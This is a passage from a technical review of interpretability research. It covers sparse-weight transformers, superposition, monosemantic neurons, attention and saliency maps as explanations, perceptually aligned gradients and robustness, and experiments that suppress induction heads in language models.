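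The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. Another circuit, which tracks nested lists, averages its bracket detector over the whole text. The researchers therefore predicted that long lists would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The model made those mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability.

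Part of the sixteenfold difference follows from how Gao and colleagues counted connections. They counted every non-zero weight between two parts of the circuit, so ten inputs feeding ten neurons have 100 connections in a dense circuit but may have only a dozen in a sparse one. The successful prediction about long lists is better evidence that sparsity makes a model easier to understand, because it doesn't depend on how connections are counted.

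At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser raised the loss. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both loss and interpretability, so a big enough sparse model can match a small dense one. However, Gao and colleagues describe these sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. They had not found a way to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which was not true of an ordinary dense model.

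Gao and colleagues also tested whether their models used the circuits. Deleting a circuit's few parts while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task, which is good evidence that the sparse models use these circuits. The evidence about ordinary, dense models is weaker, because a dense model may do the same task in another way. The shared mistakes on long lists suggest that some dense models use a similar method. The team has also begun training sparse models to imitate dense ones layer by layer.

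### Varying superposition with weight decay

A direct way to estimate what a network loses by avoiding superposition is to change how much superposition it has. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) did this in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a toy network with m dimensions, much like the one Gorton and Lewis used. They varied the weight decay rather than how often features occur, since changing feature frequency also changes the test. Positive decay shrank the features' directions until the network stored only the most common features. Negative decay pushed the length of every direction towards 1, so the network stored nearly all the features and let them overlap.

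At the same width, networks with more superposition had lower loss, and they gained more from extra width. With little superposition, the error comes from the features that the network ignores, so it depends on how common those features are. If a feature's frequency is proportional to 1 / rank^1.2, theory predicts a loss proportional to 1 / m^0.2, where m is the width, so doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, the error comes from overlaps between the directions that represent features. When many directions are packed into m dimensions, the squared overlap between two of them is typically about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. This held for a wide range of feature frequencies.

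Weight decay has the same problem as β in a β-VAE, because it changes both how many features the network keeps and how much they overlap. The two effects are nearly inseparable here, since a network with fewer dimensions than features can avoid overlap only by dropping some features, as the superposition argument predicts. The experiment shows how large this loss of features is when a network has too few dimensions, but it can't show that real networks have too few.

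Liu and colleagues argue that language models have too few dimensions to give each token its own, since they represent more than 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, they found strong superposition and a loss that fell with width roughly as their theory predicts. This part of the study compares existing models, which also differ in many other ways.

These results leave open what individual neurons do. The toy network's compressed layer has no activation function, so its coordinates have no special status and the experiment is about overlapping directions. A language model could have heavy superposition in the running representation that its layers read from and add to, and still have single-meaning neurons in its MLP layers, which are usually several times wider.

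### Were ordinary neurons already clean?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata disputes an assumption behind most of the experiments on neurons, that ordinary training produces neurons with several unrelated meanings. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately, that another 7% or so have two related jobs, and that 2–4% are not yet understood.

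This percentage can't be compared directly with the 35% of ordinary neurons that Elhage and colleagues could interpret. Their raters had two minutes and a strict rule, while Cammarata had better tools and counts a neuron as having a single meaning even if it has related secondary functions. One of his neurons first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself". A rater in 2022 might have called it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

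Cammarata's training evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier that supplied several famous examples of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. After architectural changes of a kind designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were, with the same model size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all cars, but these neurons didn't mix unrelated things. If these results are right, single-meaning neurons may have no downside in this network, and a shortage of neurons doesn't force unrelated features together. The changes probably altered much else in the network, so we can't tell from them how single-meaning neurons contribute to its accuracy.

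In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to the model's running representation. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Wang and colleagues' score and Elhage and colleagues' ratings were based only on when neurons activate, so they could have missed this kind of shared effect.

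Other results also suggest that models use individual neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Researchers had developed sparse autoencoders partly because individual neurons seemed to mix too many meanings. In *Part 2* of their study, Shone and Dunlap steered models with the outputs of single neurons about as well as with trained methods.

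According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Hilton could be right even if individual neurons are readable, because, as Elhage and colleagues had already noted, labelling each of a model's millions of neurons would not explain how they work together.

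If most neurons already have a single meaning, encouraging monosemanticity would change little, so Yan and colleagues' large gains are less likely to have come from it. Inhibiting monosemanticity would be more informative, but Wang and colleagues changed their score by hundredths of a percent per update and did not report how many neurons had become polysemantic by the end. A capable model with mostly single-meaning neurons would also show that widespread polysemanticity is unnecessary, without any need to penalize it in training.

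That last argument depends on what weak activations do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations from the expert layers of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%, which they call modest. Elhage and colleagues, however, equated a change of about 0.01 in loss with a 5% change in model size. By that conversion, a 2.9% rise on a loss of 2, or 0.058, is like making the model about a quarter smaller. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and data.

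The number of neurons is also large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share of neurons kept rises from about 8% to 18% when the count includes a group they left untouched.

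Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's strong activations matter most and are the easiest to describe, and they accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues suspected that SoLU models represented their hidden features in weak activations. If ordinary models also use weak activations to represent features that have no neuron of their own, single-meaning neurons could still have a drawback that the 2026 studies don't measure.

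## Attention and saliency maps as the property

Most people who want to know why a model gave an answer start with a map of the input that highlights the words or pixels that seem to have mattered. For text, the map often shows attention weights, which set how much of each word's representation the network passes on. For images, it is usually a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would most affect a class's score. Both kinds of map are easy to read, but they can mislead readers about what the network uses. Some researchers have tested whether training can change a network's map without changing its predictions. Others have trained networks to produce better maps, then checked whether those networks generalise better or resist attacks.

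### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied LSTMs, networks that read a text word by word and produce a vector hₜ for each position t. An attention layer gives each position a weight αₜ, and the output layer classifies the weighted average:

average = Σ αₜhₜ, where the weights add up to 1

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention shows which words caused a network's prediction. For example, if most of the attention weight in a film review falls on "waste", did that word make the network call the review negative? They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the effect of deleting the word. Attention's rank correlation with the gradient averaged only 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about baseball or hockey. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, it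 was about 0.65 on both.

They then changed the attention weights in trained networks, one text at a time, and held everything else fixed. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the prediction. They also searched for very different weights that changed the predicted probability by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, they shifted the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and got the same prediction. The main exception was hospital notes that the network classed as showing diabetes. A few words determine the classification of these notes, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

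An LSTM's vector for one word also contains information about the words around it, which may explain these results. If the vector at every position in a review already encodes that the review is negative, any set of attention weights gives the same average.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained network had produced these alternative patterns. Jain and Wallace had imposed them on a network that learned with different ones, and could pick a new pattern for every text. An average IMDB review has 179 words, which leaves 179 weights to adjust and a single number to match. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a whole second network, the adversary, to copy the first one's predictions while attending to different words:

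loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

The first term is the gap between the two networks' predicted probabilities, and the second is the KL divergence between their attention weights. The table reports attention differences on a related scale, from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. F1 combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1. The uniform network gives every word the same weight.

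| Dataset | Ordinary F1 | Uniform F1 | Adversary F1 | Difference in predictions | Difference in attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes notes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.41 |
| Anaemia notes | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.48 |
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.51 |
| IMDB reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.41 |

Networks trained only to copy the predictions, with λ at zero, differed from the original in attention by 0.04 to 0.10, so the penalty produced most of the difference. How far attention could move without a large drop in F1 depended on the task. At λ = 0.001, the IMDB adversary reached a difference of 0.62 and still had an F1 of 0.905, but the diabetes adversary reached a difference of 0.65 and its F1 fell to 0.690.

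### What the adversary shows about ordinary networks

The adversary proves that networks can make the same predictions with different attention. One example is enough to prove this, just as one is enough to prove that a property is dispensable, and neither proof needs an exclusion restriction. But the adversary doesn't show that the ordinary network's attention is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter draw a similar distinction when they call attention an explanation but not *the* explanation.

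Jain and Wallace's shuffling is more direct evidence of whether an ordinary network relies on its attention, because it changes attention in that network. If a prediction stays the same under almost any attention weights, it didn't depend much on where the attention went. The network had never trained with shuffled weights, however, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation should rely only on perturbations the model has trained for. That objection is weaker when the output stays the same than when it changes, since a change may just reflect unfamiliar input.

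Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether attention gives more weight to informative words. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately and combines the results with fixed weights taken from another network. The table shows its F1 score.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
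| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary (λ = 0.001) | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with ordinary attention weights than with weights it learned itself. It did worse with the IMDB adversary's attention weights than with equal weights, even though the adversary classified reviews well. The adversary's LSTM had therefore presumably moved information about sentiment to positions whose own words reveal little about it.

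The test shows that ordinary attention carries information about the text, but not that the network's predictions depend on it. The weights may also reveal the LSTM's answer. If an LSTM attends to "brilliant" in reviews it classes as positive and to "dull" in those it classes as negative, the simple classifier can use the weights to copy the LSTM's decision, which was based on the whole text. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) has a similar limitation. It fed maps from one translation model into the attention of another, and the best maps, including attention, raised the second model's translation score by 20 to 30 points. But the maps came from translations the first model had already written, and could have carried information about them.

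Wiegreffe and Pinter left two news datasets out of these tests because uniform attention did almost as well there as learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them). They reason that attention can't explain a prediction if the network doesn't need it, but a network may use attention even when it could do without it.

### Attention in later work

The adversarial result may also be specific to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but failed to produce different attention. The early studies also provide little evidence about today's language models because they mostly used classifiers, as *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out. However,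 ablations of transformers suggest similar caution about attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites two 2019 studies in which the heads with the largest attention weights were not necessarily the most important, and heads that attended strongly to neighbouring words were among the least important.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trained existing language models to use as few attention connections as possible while keeping their loss near a target. GPT-2 ended up with 0.22% of its connections active on average, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo ended up with 0.44% active, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Both models could therefore lose nearly all their attention connections with little increase in loss, although suppressing syntactic attention in BERT had clearly harmed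 that model.

Sparse attention is also better evidence of where a head gets its information in one respect, because the head can't take information directly from a position with a weight of exactly zero. A large weight is still ambiguous, because the vector at that position may hold information from other positions. The map also describes the sparse model, not the original.

### Training saliency into the right region

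Saliency maps raise a more practical question. A classifier trained on X-rays from two hospitals may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, and researchers often look for this mistake by checking whether the map highlights the relevant anatomy. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, tested whether classifiers generalise better when training corrects their maps. One of their methods, GradMask, penalizes saliency outside a region marked as relevant:

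loss = classification loss + λ × size of the gradient outside the region

The gradient here is of the difference between the two class scores. An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), does the same with the gradient of the sum of the log probabilities. ActDiff, which the team introduced, shuffles the pixels outside the region and penalizes the distance between the network's representations of the original and shuffled images, instead of penalizing gradients. As a control, the team also trained networks on shuffled images only.

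The first experiment used 500 artificial images, and the network had to distinguish images with one cross from images with two. The position of a box in a corner indicated the correct answer, but in the test images it indicated the wrong one. In this experiment, networks with better maps also generalised better.

The results on X-rays were different. For detecting an enlarged heart, 90% of the positive training cases came from one of two imaging centres, and for detecting pneumonia, 90% came from one of two camera views. Both test sets reversed the pattern. The team trained ResNet-18 classifiers with ten seeds per method. The table shows AUC, the chance that a network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Overlap is the area shared by the relevant region and the most salient pixels, divided by the total area the two cover.

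| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled images only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff improved generalisation the most but made the saliency maps slightly worse. GradMask produced the best maps, but its classifier did no better than guessing. Viviano and colleagues found no reliable link between better maps and better generalisation in real data, and came to doubt that saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation.

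ActDiff and the shuffled-image control show that a network can generalise better without a better saliency map. The evidence that better maps don't help is weaker. The ordinary network's AUC of 0.20 means that it was relying on the camera view, which led it to wrong predictions. The network trained with GradMask scored 0.49, which is about chance and so no use for diagnosis, but it suggests that the network had largely stopped relying on the view, which was the purpose of the penalty.

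The overlap score may also be a poor measure of whether a network uses the right evidence. For the heart task, the relevant region was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. If one centre's images have higher contrast throughout, a network can identify the centre from inside the circle, and penalties outside the circle won't prevent it. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't remove misleading features inside the region.

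The gains are probably a best case, because the team tuned each method and chose when to stop training on validation images with the same reversed pattern as the test set, images a hospital would rarely have. The gains also depend on there being a shortcut to remove. When the heart data had none, ordinary training scored 0.93, GradMask scored only 0.94 even though it improved the maps, and ActDiff fell to 0.63.

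*From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It finds that training predictions and explanations together improves performance on unfamiliar kinds of data and makes explanations more faithful. This doesn't show that either improvement caused the other, since the training method could have produced both separately. A penalty on gradients also makes the network's output less sensitive to small changes in the input, which might improve performance by itself. Applying GradMask to a randomly placed region of the same size would show how much the location matters.

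### Why gradients resemble objects

It is surprising that gradient-based saliency maps make sense, because a classifier's gradients can change without changing its probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives an image a dog score of 3 and a cat score of 1. Its probabilities depend only on the difference, 2. Now add ten times the brightness of the top-left pixel to both scores. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each score now marks that pixel as very important. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made this argument in general form in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and asked why real gradients still tend to highlight the object.

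Under their hypothesis, a classifier is also an accidental model of what images look like. If f(x) is an image's score for a class, one can read exp(f(x)) as proportional to the image's probability among images of that class. The gradient of f then points towards more typical members of the class. If this implicit density model is close to the real distribution of images, the gradients should look like parts of real objects.

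Srinivas and Fleuret tested the idea by training the match up or down. To improve it they used score matching, which adds this penalty, along with a small term for stability:

λ × (sum of the second derivatives of f + ½ × squared length of its gradient)

The penalty is low when f has a peak at each real image, where it has little slope and curves downward in every direction. "Anti-score-matching" rewards upward curvature, up to a limit, to worsen the match. A third network was penalised only for the length of its gradient. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. To judge the implicit model, the researchers started from random images, adjusted the pixels to raise a class's score, and counted how often a separate classifier recognised the result.

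| Training | Test accuracy | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Gradient-length penalty | 76.6% | 80.1% |

The saliency maps followed the same pattern. When Srinivas and Fleuret blanked out the pixels that each map ranked lowest, accuracy fell least with score matching and the gradient-length penalty, and most with anti-score-matching. Maps from the first two networks were also better than the ordinary network's maps at finding pixels that could be removed with little effect on the ordinary network's accuracy. A good-looking map may therefore reflect where the object is more than how the particular network that produced it works. The researchers advise against using the gradients of class scores to explain classifiers.

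This design is stronger than most because it moves the property in both directions. But the gradient-length penalty contains only part of the score-matching objective and did at least as well as score matching. Srinivas and Fleuret infer that the penalty also improves the density model, though it wasn't designed to. A simpler explanation is that smoother functions have less noisy gradients. This also fits the bad result from anti-score-matching, which makes the function curve more sharply. The ranking of the two best methods is also uncertain, because score matching's results ranged from 41% to 86% across other settings that kept accuracy above 70%.

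### Do human-looking gradients make a network robust?

Networks that resist adversarial attacks tend to have gradients that resemble objects. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) reports such gradients in networks that were never trained on attacked images. Randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of an image, made these networks robust.

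Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse by training for the gradients directly:

loss = task loss + λ × Σ (1 − cosine similarity between gradient and target), summed over the classes

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. The simplest targets point from the training image towards another image of the class or towards the class's average image. The best targets came from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Each of these is the direction in which the model changes a noisy image when given the class, minus the direction in which it changes the image when not given the class.

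The table shows accuracy on clean images and under two versions of AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The versions limit either the total change to the image or the change to each pixel. The adversarially trained networks learned from attacks that limit the total change.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Total change limited | Each pixel limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
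| CIFAR-10 | Class-average targets | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| STL | Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| STL | Diffusion targets | 74.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| STL | Adversarial | 55.0% | 46.0% | 23.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 61.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Diffusion targets | 57.4% | 25.2% | 5.5% |

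The networks weren't trained on any attacked images, but on STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they were much more robust than adversarially trained networks. Some of AutoAttack's methods don't use gradients, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain this robustness. Increasing λ made the gradients look more human and the networks more robust.

Smoothing is harder to rule out. Ganz and colleagues stress that their penalty acts on the gradient's direction and ignores its length. But whether a small attack of limited total size succeeds depends on that length relative to the gap between the class scores, as with the Jacobian. Alignment can therefore help only if the gradient also becomes shorter relative to the gap, or if the function curves less.

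Alignment could plausibly make the function smoother. Suppose a network's score must fall by 10 between dogs and cats. A slope of 1 is enough if the network relies on a visible difference of 10 units between the images, but it needs a slope of 100 if it relies on a faint pattern that differs by 0.1 units. With the steeper slope, an attacker can reverse the answer with a change one hundredth the size. Training the gradient to point along the visible difference would therefore make the network both smoother and more robust. Smoothing would then be how alignment produces robustness, not a rival explanation for it. But the penalty might also smooth the function for reasons unrelated to alignment, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

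### Separating alignment from smoothness

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, came closer to separating the two. They trained Swin transformers on ImageNet with a penalty that either shortened the gradient or aligned its direction with the edges in the image. The last column gives the correlation between the trained network's saliency and those edges.

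| Training | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Correlation with edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | −0.45 |
| Length penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% | 0.56 |
| Edge alignment | 76.8% | 35.0% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% | 0.56 |

The length penalty produced edge-like gradients even though it didn't target edges. It also gave more robustness than edge alignment did, with slightly less alignment, so small gradients seem to matter more than edge-like ones. Edge alignment still achieved over 60% of the robustness of adversarial training, which the researchers take as evidence that human-looking gradients directly cause robustness. Their other attempts at edge alignment, which used the gradient of the loss or the saliency map itself, didn't work well, so the benefit depends on which gradient the penalty aligns.

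They also found why earlier length penalties had worked poorly. When trained with the penalty, a ResNet-50 with the usual ReLU activation had only 6.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 30.0% for one with GELU, a smooth alternative. Adversarial training gave about 32% with either activation. A training intervention may therefore fail because the architecture can't be trained effectively with the penalty, in which case the failure is little evidence about whether the property matters.

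*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation for why smoothing makes gradients align better with human perception. A network loses no accuracy by ignoring changes that never occur among real images, but it has to respond to the changes that distinguish one class from another. A smoothness penalty therefore first removes the part of the gradient that corresponds to unrealistic changes. On CIFAR-10, the gradients became more like those of a diffusion model as the penalty grew. Once the penalty began to suppress useful responses, accuracy fell sharply and the resemblance weakened, so the most heavily smoothed networks did not have the gradients best aligned with human perception.

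Their theorem also shows why alignment can't guarantee robustness. For small amounts of noise, alignment measures the share of a network's sensitivity that is to unrealistic changes, and that share can be small even when the network is very sensitive overall. *DeepDefense* (2025), which aligns gradients with features at every layer, has a related limit because its proof covers only small perturbations perpendicular to the features.

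Even very robust networks may be less human-like than their gradients suggest. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the images a network recognises. The match improved with robustness, but in the most robust networks it was only slightly better than chance. Recognisable gradients can also weaken privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that more robust networks generally give more recognisable gradients to attackers trying to reconstruct private training data, and leak more of that data.

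## Displacement: the measure falls and the function survives

Displacement occurs when a penalty lowers a measure but the function survives in another form. Leavitt and Morcos mostly did not find it, but Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. To stop language models from learning to copy repeated text, they penalized the attention pattern that normally does the copying. The pattern faded, but the models still copied.

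### Induction heads

The heads that do this copying are called induction heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define them by their behaviour on random tokens that repeat, such as

lamp fish seven cloud lamp fish seven

The next token should be "cloud", because "cloud" followed "seven" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers produce this prediction together. The first, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came just before, so the position of "cloud" includes a record of "seven". The second, the induction head, uses that record to attend from the latest "seven" to the position of "cloud", and makes "cloud" more likely as the next token.

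An induction head therefore has to attend to the right place (prefix matching) and then raise the probability of the token it finds there (copying). The prefix-matching score measures only the attention. It is the head's average attention weight from each token in the repeat to the token that followed it the first time. If the weight is 0.9 from the second "lamp" to the first "fish", 0.8 from the second "fish" to the first "seven", and 0.7 from the second "seven" to "cloud", the head's score is 0.8.

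Induction heads attracted attention because they form at the point in training when in-context learning abruptly improves. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to do better on later parts, such as working out what task to do from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, when induction heads also formed. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, even in large models.

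They also named a confound. The model might be learning at that moment to combine its layers in general, which could produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. To get beyond timing, they changed the architecture. When a head searches the text, it compares what it is looking for with a vector at each position, called a key. They made each key a mixture:

new key = w × own key + (1 − w) × key of the previous token

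The model learns w for each head. One layer can now do what normally takes two, since each key already contains information about the preceding token. One-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier.

This is a real training intervention, but it is fat-handed because it helps any mechanism that relies on information about the preceding token. Removing induction heads from small trained models also greatly reduced in-context learning, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that such an ablation doesn't show that the formation of these heads caused the ability to develop.

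### Penalizing the score

To find out, Şahin and colleagues needed a model that had never learned to copy. An appendix describes their first attempt, which was to add the prefix-matching score to the loss:

loss = task loss + λ × average prefix-matching score over all heads

One version computed the score on random repeated sequences, which the model processed separately from its training text. The model overfitted to these sequences, and both prefix matching and copying stayed intact on natural text. Random tokens look nothing like prose, so a model can easily learn to treat the two differently.

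The other version computed the score on the training text itself, at the positions where copying would give the right answer. The score now fell on natural and random text alike. Yet at both of the penalty strengths the researchers show, the model still learned to repeat random sequences. Its attention maps revealed that it was reading from one position further along. In the example, the two patterns would look like this:

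| Current token | Correct next token | Usual pattern attends to | Shifted pattern attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp (5th) | fish | fish (2nd) | seven (3rd) |
| fish (6th) | seven | seven (3rd) | cloud (4th) |
| seven (7th) | cloud | cloud (4th) | lamp (5th) |

The shifted pattern presumably works because previous-token heads store information about each token at the next position. In the last row, the position of the second "lamp" records that "cloud" came before it, which is all the model needs. A head that attended only to the shifted positions would have a prefix-matching score of 0 but could still copy perfectly.

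The penalty failed to prevent copying, but the experiment shows that copying does not require the usual attention pattern, because these models copied without much of it.

Şahin and colleagues also tried to remove induction heads directly. Whenever a head's score passed 0.3, they reset its weights to random values. This led a model with 160 million parameters to form about three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the information about those heads that the optimizer stores to set the size of each update, training got stuck and all the heads' scores rose.

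*Iterative Recursive Attention Model for Interpretable Sequence Classification* (2018) anticipated this kind of loophole. Its model reads a text in several steps and writes a summary after each one. A penalty discourages the model from attending to the same words in different steps. The paper notes that the model could avoid the penalty by attending to any of the words in the first step and only to its latest summary in later steps.

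### Removing the reward for copying

Training still rewarded copying in all of these attempts, because repeated text is common and copying predicts it well. Şahin and colleagues removed that reward with a method called Hapax, named after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text. A prediction doesn't count towards the loss if the correct token has followed the current token earlier in the context. If the sequence above continued with "cloud", the predictions of the second "fish", "seven" and "cloud" would not count. The prediction of the second "lamp" would, because "lamp" had never followed "cloud" before. The repeated text stays in the model's input, but predicting those repeated tokens correctly doesn't lower the loss.

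An ordinary model and a Hapax model, each with a billion parameters, were trained on the same 41.7 billion tokens, but the Hapax model's loss excluded 31.7% of them. By the end of training, the Hapax model was 66% less accurate, in relative terms, than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Twelve of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point, compared with one in the Hapax model.

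Dropping almost a third of the tokens might reduce copying regardless of which tokens are dropped. To test this, the researchers trained a control model, dropping the same number of randomly chosen tokens from each context. After 5,000 steps, it continued 93.5% of random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the Hapax model. The reduction in copying therefore depended on which tokens were dropped, not how many.

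The main question was whether the Hapax model could still learn from examples when the answer isn't there to copy. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, it should answer "Cairo". Şahin and colleagues call such tasks abstractive and tested 34 of them, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. They therefore ran a second test that excluded examples with the right answer. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

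| Task group | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8 tasks) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of single words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying whole passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
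| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The Hapax model did about as well as the ordinary model on the standard test and better when the answer was excluded. With the answer excluded, both models began to improve at about the same point in training. In a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, Hapax scored 25.2% to the ordinary model's 23.0% on the standard test, and 30.3% to 18.4% with the answer excluded.

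Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, gave the opposite impression because it jumped in the ordinary model but got worse during Hapax training. When Şahin and colleagues compared the models only on tokens that copying can't predict, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The original measure had therefore mostly detected copying.

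The link between induction heads and in-context learning does hold for copying tasks. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small transformer's behaviour on one such task to 19 quantities, three of which form an induction head. The loss fell as these three grew, and training followed nearly the same course when only they could change.

### Does Hapax remove copying or reverse it?

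Hapax removes the reward for copying and also penalizes it. At every position that still counts toward the loss, the correct token has not followed the current token before, so repeating an earlier continuation is always wrong. For example, if a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" several times, the prediction after "Mrs" is excluded from the loss when "Dursley" follows again. When "Mrs Potter" first appears, the prediction counts, and the model is penalized for predicting "Dursley".

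A model has to find an earlier continuation before it can avoid repeating it. The search for earlier matches could therefore survive in a Hapax model with its effect reversed, and some of it seems to. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores made the repeated token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. A low score for continuing repeated sequences could mean either that a model can't find the earlier token or that it finds the token and makes it less likely.

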